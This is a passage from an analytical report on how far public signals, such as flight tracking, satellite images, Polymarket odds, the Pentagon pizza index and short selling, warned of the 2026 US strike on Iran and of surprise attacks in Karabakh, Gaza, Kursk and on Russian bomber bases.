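Trump also cancelled attacks that he said he had planned. On 18 May he announced that, at the request of Gulf allies, he was holding off on a strike due the next day (Price, 2026, *Trump says he's called off Iran strike planned for Tuesday*). On 1 August he called off another because talks were progressing (Axios, 2026, *Trump cancels Iran attack, citing progress in negotiations*). Alhurra, apparently describing the same episode, reported that officials had spent 78 hours preparing what would have been the largest American air campaign in the region in years. These announcements may have been partly bluff. If they were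 true, even someone who had read the American plans in January, February, May and August would have raised several false alarms.

### Who benefits from the data

On 9 February, eight days before the F-22s crossed, Major Claire Randolph of the US Air Force complained publicly about the people following its aircraft. At a session on the lessons of the June 2025 strikes, she said the "Twitter feeds of randos" were collecting information that the military would treat as "secret or maybe even top secret" if its own analysts had compiled it. Straight Arrow News' *'Twitter randos' are tracking US military flights* reports the speech and several replies.

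Randolph's argument rests on what analysts call the mosaic effect, in which harmless facts become sensitive when somebody combines them. Nico Dekens, a former Dutch police intelligence analyst, accepted part of the argument. He advised trackers not to post routes, arrival times or tail numbers, and to delay or generalise anything that could help someone aim a weapon. He also thought the Air Force could do more to protect itself, for example by using temporary identification codes. Zaki Khalid, who runs a training firm in Pakistan, argued that armies should stop trying to control such information and get better at deception, such as American planners' use of decoy bombers the previous June.

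The opening of the war is evidence against the strongest version of Randolph's complaint. Amateurs had published the build-up in detail for weeks, and the attackers still caught Khamenei and his senior officials above ground. The United States needed to keep the day of the attack secret, and public tracking did not reveal it.

Commercial images could also have helped Iran find targets for its retaliation. Its missiles and drones hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). Washington asked suppliers to withhold images, but the request did not bind MizarVision, which is based in Shanghai. In the last week before the war, MizarVision's pictures showed the F-22s in Israel, the E-3s in Saudi Arabia, and ships and aircraft at Diego Garcia. American reporters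 also used the pictures, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Buildup Against Iran Continues* relied on them for its count of the F-22s.

CNN reported that Russia was giving Iran satellite images and other intelligence on American forces, so the limits on American companies probably did more to keep Western journalists from seeing the damage than to keep Iran from finding targets. During the war, Iran's Tasnim news agency published its own satellite images of wrecked American buildings. CBS News had to wait until September for photographs from serving soldiers, one of whom said the public had not been told how bad the damage was.

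In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) looked for a more direct link by examining four of the bases that Iran hit hardest. He found that Google Maps labelled buildings inside each one. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, the labels marked the headquarters and a gym, both of which Iran destroyed, and Google's reviews showed when the gym was busiest. He confirmed the headquarters from a group photograph that the US military had published. Reuters reported in May that US officials believed adversaries were using commercially sold location data to target troops.

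None of this proves that Iran used the maps. The bases were never secret, and the experts Vandermeersch consulted said the labels could have helped but Iran had other sources. An old map is enough to target a headquarters or a radar, which stays in place, but targeting a parked E-3 takes a recent image because the plane may be gone in an hour. A government that wants to protect its troops would therefore gain more from cleaning up the maps than from silencing people who count tankers over the Azores. Google accepts government requests to blur or remove sensitive details, but the labels at Camp Buehring were still online in November, eight months after the war began.

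## Betting markets and pizza restaurants near the Pentagon

Betting prices and restaurant traffic near the Pentagon are supposed to show that people who already know about an attack are betting on it or staying late at work and ordering dinner, whereas tanker flights and embassy evacuations show what a government is doing. An article in the US Army's intelligence journal has proposed betting odds as a leading indicator of security threats. Researchers can test that idea because Polymarket, where most of the suspicious war bets took place, records every trade on a public ledger, including losing bets. There is no comparable record for the pizza theory.

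### Reading a price as a probability

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a typical contract, a Yes share pays one dollar if the United States strikes Iran by 28 February 2026 and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain by buying below 30 cents or selling above it, so the price should settle near the traders' combined estimate. A price of 20 cents therefore means roughly a 20% chance. The match is imperfect, since some people buy Yes shares as insurance and will pay more than they think the shares are worth.

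The deadline matters as much as the price. Polymarket listed the Iran question with 63 deadlines in 2026, according to Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, a study of all 1.24 billion trades on the site up to September. On 21 February, a week before the attack, a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, a strike by 31 March 63 cents and a strike by 31 December 75 cents. A strike in February would settle all three contracts, so the prices fit together:

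P(by 28 February | by 31 December) = 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 27%

Traders thought an attack was likely within the year but doubted that it would come that week, so looking only at the February contract would have been misleading.

### The price before 28 February

A contract with a fixed deadline also loses value as the deadline approaches, even if nobody's opinion changes. To remove this effect, the third column below assumes that a strike was equally likely on each remaining day:

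chance per day = 1 − (1 − price)^(1 / days left)

The first three prices come from Fan and colleagues, and the last comes from *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), a study by the law professors Mitts and Ofir.

| 2026 | Price of a strike by 28 February | Implied chance per day | Public events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | About 60 cents | 3% | The first carrier has been in the Arabian Sea for four days |
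| 21 February | 20 cents | 3% | Fighters and tankers are crossing the Atlantic; the date many trackers expected |
| 27 February, a day before the attack | 7 cents | 4% | Talks in Geneva have ended without a deal |
| 28 February, 71 minutes before the news | 17 cents | 17% | Nothing new |

The price fell from 60 cents to 7, but the implied daily chance hardly changed, despite the second carrier and more than 150 aircraft. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported prices on 23 February that imply a similar daily chance. A contract on a strike by the 27th then cost 13 cents, or just under 3% a day. Traders were confident that an attack was likely but had almost no view about its date, and a careful observer could have concluded little more from the aircraft and ships.

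In the hours before the attack, some suspected insiders paid as little as 10 cents for bets on a strike by Saturday midnight, Washington time, which implied odds of nine to one against. By the early hours of Saturday the price was 17 cents, about five times the usual daily figure, but that still implied odds of about five to one against. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC traders bet large sums on an imminent attack. The strikes began at 06:15. The market therefore gave some warning of timing, but about an hour ahead, after midnight in Washington, and the price still implied that a strike that day was unlikely.

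The earlier alarm was about as misleading in the other direction. On 14 January, when staff were leaving the American base in Qatar, the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, which implies a 78% chance, but no strike came. The 78% forecast in January and the 17% forecast on the last night before the attack have Brier scores of 0.61 and 0.69, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Polymarket's event page *US strikes Iran by...?* lists 45 deadlines, all of which drew bets, that passed without a strike before the attack.

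### The accounts that won

Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain records, identified six accounts that together made about $1.2 million on the attack. Mitts and Ofir say all six were newly created. One of them, "Magamyman", bet $87,000 about 71 minutes before the news, according to Quartz, and made about $553,000.

Newspapers searched the ledger in different ways and found different groups of accounts. According to The Daily Beast, the Financial Times identified 13 accounts that staked $66,993 and made $330,000. The accounts placed about half of their bets in the last six hours, and 12 of the 13 were a few days old. The New York Times found that more than 150 accounts had each bet at least $1,000 on Friday that the United States would attack by Saturday. At least 16 accounts made more than $100,000 each from bets placed on Friday and Saturday, according to the blogger kimjc00's summary,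 *Hundreds of bets placed on Saturday's attack on Friday*.

Similar bets came before the earlier attacks. In the 24 hours before Israel's attack in June 2025, one account staked tens of thousands of dollars on it at odds of about 10% and won $128,000. The Guardian traced the wallet to a social media account that gave its location as a kibbutz in northern Israel. Nine days later, according to Der Standard's *Profiting from War*, another account bet nearly $9,000 on an American strike at similar odds and won over $100,000. Hours before the raid on Caracas in January 2026, an account made its largest bets on the removal of Nicolás Maduro. Mitts and Ofir put its stake at $38,500 and its profit at about $485,000.

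### Suspicion and proof

None of this shows who the winners were. Nicolas Waisman, the head of Bubblemaps, later raised his count to nine accounts that had won more than $2.4 million with 98% accuracy, but told CoinDesk that he had no evidence they were military or even American, according to ForkLog. The accounts had also lost small bets on 20 February, which he thought were deliberate losses meant to avoid suspicion. But American and Israeli planners were then preparing to strike on the 21st, and weather delayed the attack, so the bettors could have lost unintentionally, whether they knew the plan or were guessing.

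Public events on 27 February gave bettors reason to suspect an attack, as the American embassy in Israel had let its staff leave and the Geneva talks had ended without a deal. According to AlterNet's *Bettors make huge profits from suspiciously timed wagers on Iran war*, TMZ, a celebrity news site, reported that a group in a Washington restaurant had openly discussed the bombing that afternoon. If that is true, someone who overheard them could have placed one of the bets. Polymarket also has more than three million accounts, so after any surprise some of them will seem to have known in advance. Journalists rarely search for new accounts that bet heavily on an attack and lost.

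Mitts and Ofir tried to look beyond single cases by screening more than 93,000 markets. Their screen scores each account's bets in a market on their size, profit, timing and concentration on one outcome. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance produced in their simulations, and earned about $143 million. Because profit is one of the screen's criteria, the method itself accounts for part of that high win rate. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* quotes Mitts calling the work "just a statistical screen". He thinks most informed trading is impossible to prove.

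Prosecutors have brought charges in two cases. Israel indicted a reservist and a civilian in February 2026 for using classified information to bet on military operations. In April American prosecutors charged Master Sergeant Gannon Van Dyke with using secret knowledge of the Caracas raid to make $409,881 in 13 trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Van Dyke says he is innocent. Jury selection for his trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). Mitts considers the case unusual because Van Dyke used a personal email address, which made him easy to trace.

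### Do unusual bets work as a warning?

The most detailed study of insider risk is the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), published in April. It covers all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled since January 2021 and identifies 66,425 "longshot" bets, in which one account spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are fair, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. They won 14% of the time overall, 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. In most of the last twelve hours before the military markets closed, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones.

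The 52% does not measure the precision of a warning, because it counts bets on whichever outcome seemed unlikely, including bets that nothing would happen. One attack can also settle many contracts at once. The strike on 28 February decided 18 that were already trading a week before, so the winning bets come from far fewer independent events than there are bets. The study also counted hours back from a market's closing, which happens some time after the event, so a few winners may have seen the first videos before the price adjusted. An outsider following the market would not know that the closing was twelve hours away.

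Fan and colleagues tested whether purchases by certain accounts improve forecasts of whether an event will happen within one or three days. They compared forecasts based on current prices alone with forecasts that also used a day's purchases by new accounts, the largest accounts and accounts with a record of profitable timing. They scored the forecasts by the chance of ranking a day before an event above a day with no event coming, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For three days ahead, prices alone scored 0.935, and adding the purchases lowered the score to 0.923. Some accounts probably have an advantage, because those that timed events well in the first half of the data tended to do so again in the second. But the price already reflects their bets, and many of those bets come too late to help anyone else.

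Market prices give modest warning of an event. Fan and colleagues dated 208 geopolitical events by the first news report. Among the events that had a main contract trading a day earlier, 56% had a price of 50 cents or more, compared with all 51 central bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance. The median price for military strikes was 32 cents. The table below treats any reading of at least 50% as a warning that the event will happen within seven days.

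| Reading | Recall | Precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract, with the first deadline at least a week away | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| All deadlines read together | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |
| Always quoting the 3.9% base rate | 0% | – | 0.038 |

The last row follows from their figures, in which 494 of 12,573 daily readings (3.9%) came within a week before an event. Treating the price of one contract as the chance of an attack in the next week gives worse forecasts than predicting 3.9% every day. Much of the error arises because that contract's deadline often falls well after the week ends. Forecasts that combine all the deadlines beat the base rate by about an eighth, though most of their warnings are still false alarms.

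### What a false bet would look like

Waisman warned that a government could place bets to mislead an enemy. These would look like an insider's bets, with a new account buying quickly at rising prices for a near deadline when nothing was in the news. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective lists late bets on unlikely outcomes and sudden price jumps as signs of insiders, and a government could produce both deliberately. Observers could not tell deceptive bets from insider bets until the deadline passed. Deceptive bets would also be cheap compared with a military decoy. The 13 accounts in the Financial Times analysis staked less than $67,000 in total, while the decoy flight over the Pacific in June 2025 used about a dozen tankers.

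Contracts with later deadlines offer one defence against manipulation. An attack by the February deadline also meets the March deadline, so the March contract should cost at least as much. If someone pushes up the February price alone, it can rise above the March price, and other traders can profit by correcting the mismatch. Fan and colleagues found a clear mismatch of this kind on only 0.6% of days. A deceiver would have to raise the price of every later contract as well, or the effect would fade.

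Traders can have a financial reason to move the odds. In February Polymarket offered a second contract that paid out if the price of its contract on a strike by 28 February stayed above 20% for most of one hour on the 20th. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's records, shows that 235 people traded about $95,000 on the second contract. The strike contract stood at the threshold of 20 cents the next day, so a modest purchase at the right time could have decided the bet. Nobody has shown that anyone tried this, but a journalist who quoted the odds at lunchtime on the 20th would have been quoting a number that some traders had bet on.

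### Banning bets on war

American lawmakers have proposed several limits. The BETS OFF Act would ban wagers on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions, and the DEATH BETS Act, from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin, would ban contracts on war. A narrower bill would only stop officials from using non-public information to bet. Polymarket's American rival Kalshi already refuses war contracts. Polymarket tightened its rules in March and has since referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

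The usual argument for a ban, made in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026), is that insiders' bets reveal military secrets. The usual argument against, made in the Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets*, is that a market is useful because it draws private knowledge into a public price, so everyone learns from the insider's bet. Both arguments assume that the bets inform the people who watch them, and the evidence for that is weak. Iran's leaders met above ground on the morning of the attack, hours after the suspicious purchases. However, an intelligence service that could identify an account's owner would learn much more than someone watching only the price, and this danger grows with every official who bets.

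In *Trading on Violence*, the economist Rajiv Sethi raises a different objection, which applies whether or not the markets give warning. He argues that anonymous contracts could let people who commit political violence profit from it. Mitts would rather make platforms watch for misconduct, and hold them liable when they ignore it, than ban the contracts. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because Polymarket's main exchange operates offshore and bettors can disguise their location.

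Limiting how precisely contracts specify the date of an attack may be a better compromise than banning them all or allowing them all. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A winning $1,000 bet on the exact day earned an average of about $9,000, while a bet on a period longer than a week earned $1,325. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket's prices concerns timing. Dropping the daily contracts would therefore remove most of an insider's profit and keep most of what the public learns. It would, however, make the coming week harder to forecast, because that forecast depends on contracts with short deadlines.

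### Pizza

According to the pizza theory, officials preparing an attack work late and order food, which makes nearby restaurants unusually busy. The folklore goes back to the invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. In the early 1990s Frank Meeks, who owned dozens of Domino's branches around Washington, told reporters about late orders from the Pentagon and the CIA before the Gulf War.

Today's version uses Google's estimates of how busy a restaurant is instead of counting pizzas. Google bases these estimates on the phones of people who have agreed to share their location, and compares them with the usual level for that hour. A social media account called Pentagon Pizza Report has posted the readings since August 2024, sometimes with those for a nearby gay bar, on the theory that the bar empties when staff are stuck at work. The readings can include customers unconnected to the Pentagon,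 such as a football team, and may miss deliveries to the Pentagon because only the driver enters the restaurant.

Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* gives the two best-known claims. At 6:59 p.m. on 12 June 2025, almost every pizza restaurant near the Pentagon was unusually busy, and Israel attacked Iran about an hour later. On 21 June, one Papa John's was busy some hours before the American strikes on Iran, where it was already 22 June. Believers later claimed that the index had also predicted the capture of Maduro. Early in 2026, people were watching the index again for an attack on Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. The attack came just after 1 a.m. Washington time on a Saturday, and pizza restaurants are busy on Friday evenings anyway.

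Officials dismiss the theory, and a former senior Pentagon official told The Jerusalem Post that it was "fake, but funny". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, joked that he had considered ordering lots of pizza on random nights to confuse the trackers. The Pentagon's denial is weak evidence, since it would deny a working indicator too. The stronger objection is that believers report the busy nights that preceded attacks and leave out the rest. Marcel Plichta, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, points out that mealtimes and holidays regularly produce spikes that look like warnings.

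### A log that would test the pizza theory

A fair test needs a record of every evening and a definition of a spike that is set in advance. World Monitor's *Pentagon Pizza Index* already has such a definition. A restaurant counts as spiking only if it is open, at least 50% busier than usual for that hour and at least 25 points above its forecast on Google's scale, for three readings in a row, 15 minutes apart. World Monitor says nobody has shown the index to predict anything. It keeps its readings for 90 days, a period that will usually include very few attacks, so somebody would have to save them for several years.

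The log should also record evenings without data, since many restaurants close before the hours that matter. It should include readings from similar restaurants a few miles away, which would show whether rain or a big match explained a busy night. Whoever keeps the log would have to list in advance which attacks count and how soon after a spike they must occur. Crisis nights with no attack, such as 14 January 2026, are especially useful because Pentagon staff probably worked late then too.

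Invented numbers show why the fixed definition matters so much. Suppose that pizza has nothing to do with war and that each of five restaurants has a spike on 10% of evenings, independently of the others. If the rule names one restaurant, the chance of a spike on both June nights is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which would be worth investigating. If a spike at any of the five will do, the calculation changes:

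P(at least one spike) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

P(a spike on both nights) = 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 17%

The June claims resemble the looser rule, because nearly all the restaurants were busy on one night but only one Papa John's was busy on the other. That rule would raise an alarm on about 150 evenings a year. Even if a spike came before each of the year's four attacks, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be followed by an attack.

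Even if pizza restaurants near the Pentagon do get busier before attacks, this might not give the public any extra warning. On 12 June the restaurants gave one hour's notice, but the United States had started withdrawing embassy staff from Baghdad a day earlier.

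## Smaller and sudden attacks: Karabakh, Gaza, Kursk and the Russian bomber bases

The public could follow Russia's army on the Ukrainian border and the American fleet near Iran for weeks because both were large forces far from home. Attackers who move fewer forces give the public less to observe. Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023 came after two weeks of public warnings, but Hamas's assault on southern Israel, Ukraine's advance into the Kursk region and its drone attack on Russian bombers surprised nearly everyone who relied on public information.

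### Two weeks of warning in Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan's recognised borders, but about 120,000 Armenians lived there under their own government. Azerbaijan regained part of the region in a war in 2020 and blockaded the rest from December 2022. It attacked on 19 September 2023. The local forces surrendered within about a day, and almost all the Armenians then fled.

Azerbaijan buys many of its weapons from Israel, and the cargo flights that carry them from Ovda, an air base in southern Israel, were one public signal. Scharaf and Yaron (2023), in *92 Flights From Israeli Base Reveal Arms Exports to Azerbaijan*, used public aviation data to count the Azerbaijani cargo planes that had landed at Ovda since 2016. The flights had become more frequent around periods of fighting, including the 2020 war. Hetq, an Armenian investigative outlet, reported in early September that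 one plane had made the trip four times between 15 August and 2 September, and had twice returned to Ganja, a city close to Karabakh.

The Associated Press' *Israeli arms helped Azerbaijan retake Nagorno-Karabakh, to the dismay of Armenians* (2023) found at least six more landings between 1 and 17 September, about ten times the earlier average of a little over one a month. But the agency published its count in October, after the offensive, so only Hetq's figures were available as a warning.

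The flights were also a poor guide to when an attack would come. They continued after the offensive, according to The Mirror-Spectator's *More Cargo Shipped to Azerbaijan from Israeli Air Base*, and in 2024, a fairly calm year, they were nearly as frequent as in 2020. Treating a rise in flights as a sign of war would have produced a false alarm that year.

The troop movements were better evidence. On 5 September the Karabakh authorities released surveillance video of artillery and other heavy equipment moving towards the line of contact, which Armenpress reported that day in *Surveillance footage shows Azerbaijan amassing heavy military equipment*. On 7 September Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said the situation had become much worse over the past week. *Armenians alarmed by reports of Azerbaijani military buildup*, which Shahverdyan wrote from Karabakh at about that time, brought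 together Hetq's count, clips of convoys on Azerbaijani social media, and an upside-down letter A that Azerbaijani troops had painted on their vehicles.

Letters painted on Azerbaijani military vehicles attracted attention because Russian vehicles had carried a Z into Ukraine. Armies need such marks most in battle, to tell their own vehicles from the enemy's, but they also need them in exercises. Myth Detector's *Do Azerbaijani military vehicles feature the symbol Z* found that a convoy video shared as new on 9 and 10 September was a year old. A local expert told the site that the letters only identified the group a vehicle belonged to.

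Azerbaijan denied the claims, and its state television accused Armenia of preparing an escalation. Artak Beglaryan, a former senior Karabakh official, thought Azerbaijan was preparing an operation and also trying to frighten its opponents and test foreign reactions. Armenian officials had an interest in raising the alarm and had done so before. But Azerbaijan had attacked several times since 2020, so the base rate was high, and the new deployments fitted the pattern.

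The last signal was misleading. On 18 September, the day before the attack, Red Cross lorries brought flour into Karabakh by two roads at once, which looked like progress in the dispute over the blockade. From about 7 September, a careful observer could have concluded that there was a serious danger of an attack within weeks. Counting from the video of 5 September, the public had about two weeks' warning of an attack but no warning of its timing.

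### The rehearsals in Gaza

Less than three weeks later, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, sent fighters through the Israeli border barrier. They killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. For nearly three years, Hamas had been publishing videos of its training for this kind of attack.

BBC News' *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October* describes four exercises, called Strong Pillar, that Hamas held with other armed groups. The first three took place in late December of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the fourth on 12 September 2023, 25 days before the attack. In the videos, fighters drag a crewman out of a mock Israeli tank, storm buildings and take hostages at gunpoint. In 2021 a Hamas commander said the exercise was a message to Israel that its walls would not protect it. One training site was 800 metres from the barrier and within 1.6 kilometres of an Israeli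 observation tower.

Journalists worked out most of this after the attack. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the BBC located 14 training sites by matching the videos to satellite images, including old ones on Google Earth. In *Hamas militants trained for its deadly attack in plain sight*, Murphy, John and colleagues identified six sites for CNN and saw that some had spread over neighbouring farmland. Anyone could have done this work a year earlier, but these investigations do not mention any outside analyst who had used the videos to predict a mass assault.

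The published videos were also incomplete. According to the BBC, Hamas did not show its paraglider or motorcycle training until the attack had begun, although CNN found that it had filmed the paragliders more than a year earlier. The mock town in the September video had a sign with the name of an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. In *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023), a former American officer told the Associated Press that Hamas seemed to have encouraged Israel to expect raids there instead.

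The exercises were also a weak warning because three had already passed without an invasion, so a fourth hardly changed the odds. The fourth was held nearly four months earlier than usual, but it fell on the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, which offered an innocent explanation.

### What Israeli officials assumed

Some Israeli intelligence staff drew the right conclusion, but they had secret evidence. Israel learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018, according to Michigan Public (2025), and obtained a much more detailed version, which it called Jericho Wall, in May 2022. A sergeant known as V, in the signals intelligence unit 8200, compared the plan with Hamas's training. V warned that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" in an email to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October 2023, quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute.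 Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that only two or three fairly junior staff insisted that Hamas could carry it out.

Their superiors mostly saw the plan as a guide for building up Hamas's forces. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army's inquiry found it had assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one. Officers also believed that any escalation would come with plenty of warning, according to The Media Line's *Military Report*. The worst surprise attack they had planned for involved six to eight crossing points and a few dozen fighters. The army later estimated that as many as 3,000 took part in the October 7 attack.

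In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge the prevailing view. At the end of the month they largely agreed with it, and their further conclusions were due in November. Among other subjects, they studied a series of protests along the border fence, which investigators later decided had given Hamas cover to plant explosives.

Israeli television reported that Unit 8200 had noticed signs of an attack planned for Passover in April 2023, that the army had raised its alert level, and that Hamas had then called the attack off. The army recorded a false alarm. Ynet, however, says that Israeli intelligence did not detect those preparations at the time. If the television report is right, the army treated a correct warning as a false alarm, which may have made the next warning less believable.

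An external committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, Israel National News reported. Roni Numa, the retired general who led a review of how the army handled the plan, blames the army's reliance on technology, according to *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026). Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department in military intelligence, had seen the exercise videos but was still surprised by the scale of the attack. His *50 years and one day* (2026) compares the failure with the surprise of the 1973 war and finds the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack. Numa's review covered only the military.

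Hamas hid the date of its attack far more carefully than its training. Its planners avoided computers and mobile phones, and most of the attackers learned the plan only a few days before, according to Ynet's *Landlines and terror tunnels*. The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (2023) reports that the first orders went out before four on the morning of the attack and told trained men to attend dawn prayers. On 6 October a careful reader of public sources could have said that Hamas was practising to break through the fence and seize hostages, but not that it was about to do so.

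### The short sales of 2 October

Two American law professors suspected that some investors had known more. Robert Jackson, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Joshua Mitts looked for unusual short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Their paper, *Trading on Terror?* (2023), concentrated on a New York-listed fund that tracks Israeli shares, using daily figures for trades outside the public exchanges.

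On a normal day in September, investors sold about 1,600 of the fund's shares short, or 17% of trading volume. On 2 October 2023, five days before the attack, they sold 227,820 short, or 99% of volume, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* (2023). Two trades that afternoon, of 50,733 and 174,869 shares, accounted for nearly all of these. Among 3,570 trading days since 2009, the day ranked 30th by number of shares sold short and 15th by their proportion of volume. The professors found a similar jump on 3 April 2023, two days before the Passover attack that Hamas had reportedly planned.

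Jackson and Mitts also looked at two other markets. On the Tel Aviv exchange, short positions in Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks, grew from 8.9 million shares in mid-September to nearly 13.4 million on 5 October. In New York, investors opened more Israeli-company options expiring on 13 October, relative to those expiring later. The same test on options expiring on 22 September showed no such gap. They concluded that traders had probably anticipated the attack and profited from it, but said they could not identify the traders.

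The first objection was that the paper had treated prices in agorot, hundredths of a shekel, as prices in shekels, and so put the profit on the new Leumi positions at 3.2 billion shekels. The authors corrected the figure to about 32 million, but their revised draft still gave 98 billion shekels for the whole Leumi position, where the same calculation produces 98 million.

Israeli officials also disputed the finding itself. The Israel Securities Authority reviewed the trading twice and found nothing suspicious, according to Globes' *ISA*. It said that average short positions in Tel Aviv had fallen before the attack, the opposite of what the paper reported. According to Rethinking65's *Did ETF Investors Profit from Hamas Attack?* (2023), an executive of the exchange said that an Israeli bank with strict controls held the Leumi position. He told Globes that anyone selling short in Tel Aviv must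 sign a lending agreement with an exchange member, so a front for Hamas would be easy to trace.

Mitts replied, correctly, that the regulator had not examined the New York fund or the options. It supervises only trading in Israel. Others questioned the New York evidence. A finance blog found that on the same day short sales exceeded 90% of the reported volume in funds tracking Canada, Brazil, Norway, Britain, Denmark and Egypt, according to Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023). That was the first trading day of a new quarter, when large investors often rearrange their holdings. Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War* quotes a short seller who pointed out that the figures cover only part of the market.

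The ranking is less striking than it sounds. Thirty days in 3,570 is about two a year, so the chance of at least one such day among the five trading days before the attack, if they fall at random, is:

1 − (1 − 30/3,570)⁵ ≈ 4%

That is unusual, but the professors also examined several markets and measures, which gave them more chances to find something odd. The April jump supports their case, though that support depends on the television report about Passover.

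Their data also suggest an innocent explanation. The proportion of the fund's lendable shares out on loan jumped on 4 October, when the trades of 2 October settled, and fell sharply the next day. The professors took this to mean that the short seller had quickly bought shares from existing investors who wanted to sell a large block. If so, those investors may have been selling for ordinary reasons, and nobody held a large bet against the fund on 7 October. The Economist's estimate of a $1 million profit assumes instead that one investor kept the position open until after the attack.

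The trades had little value as a public warning, whoever made them. Jackson and Mitts found no general link between jumps in the fund's short sales and its price a week later, so an outsider could not have used such a jump to predict a fall. They thought the lack of a link made the October trades more suspicious, because an ordinary trader would have had no reason to expect a profit. American regulators can see who placed the trades, and could settle whether those traders had advance knowledge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the SEC examined more than 9.5 million trades and found no evidence that anyone with advance knowledge had profited.

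### Into Kursk

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed from the Sumy region into Kursk, in western Russia. Within a week Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometres. The advance surprised volunteers who had been mapping the war every day for more than two years.

The brigades involved were already mobilised, equipped and experienced, so Ukraine did not need to call up reserves or build field camps. They only had to drive to another part of the country, as Ukrainian units routinely did. Sending them also made obvious sense as a defensive move, because Russia had opened a new front near Kharkiv in May and Ukrainian officials had warned that Sumy might be next. Many soldiers thought they had come to train or to guard the border, and learned their real task only a day or so before the attack. They hid their vehicles in woods near the border.

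Ukrainian troop movements also drew less public attention than Russian ones. Publishing them has been a crime in Ukraine since March 2022, so the people best placed to film the convoys had strong reasons not to post clips, whereas in 2021 Russian residents had freely filmed their own army's trains. Many foreign trackers also sympathised with Ukraine and avoided giving its positions away.

Russia's army seems to have had warnings. The Guardian saw, but could not verify, papers that Ukraine said it had captured in Kursk. They contained warnings of an incursion dating from January 2024, and by June they mentioned Sudzha, the town that Ukraine took first. Andrei Gurulev, a Russian member of parliament and retired general, said on television that a report of the preparations had gone up the chain of command about a month before the attack, and that the reply was not to panic.

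Even after Ukrainian troops crossed the border, the scale of the attack was unclear. Russia's defence ministry first spoke of up to 300 Ukrainian fighters. Russian volunteers fighting for Ukraine had made brief raids across the border in 2023 and in March 2024, so another raid was the natural guess. Public observers did not predict the attack, and they took a day or two to recognise what kind of attack it was.

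### Lorries beside the bombers

For its next big surprise attack, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid 117 small drones inside Russia. On 1 June 2025 it launched them at air bases where Russia kept the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them.

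The drones had travelled on ordinary lorries, under the roofs of wooden cabins. The lorries parked within a few kilometres of the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and operators controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. President Zelensky said the preparation had taken a year and a half.

Commercial satellites regularly photographed the Russian bomber bases, and anyone could buy pictures of the bombers standing in the open. These pictures were useful to the attacker but gave the defender no warning, because a wooden cabin on a lorry looks the same from space whatever is inside. Only radio and internet traffic crossed the border on the day of the attack, so aircraft trackers had nothing to follow. The small group who knew the plan did not need to move troops or evacuate diplomats.

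In September 2023 Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said publicly that the drones that had just struck an airfield at Pskov had taken off from inside Russia. A careful observer in May 2025 could therefore have said that Russian bombers were vulnerable to drones launched nearby. But that would not have counted as a warning, because it had been true for 21 months and gave no date by which to expect an attack.

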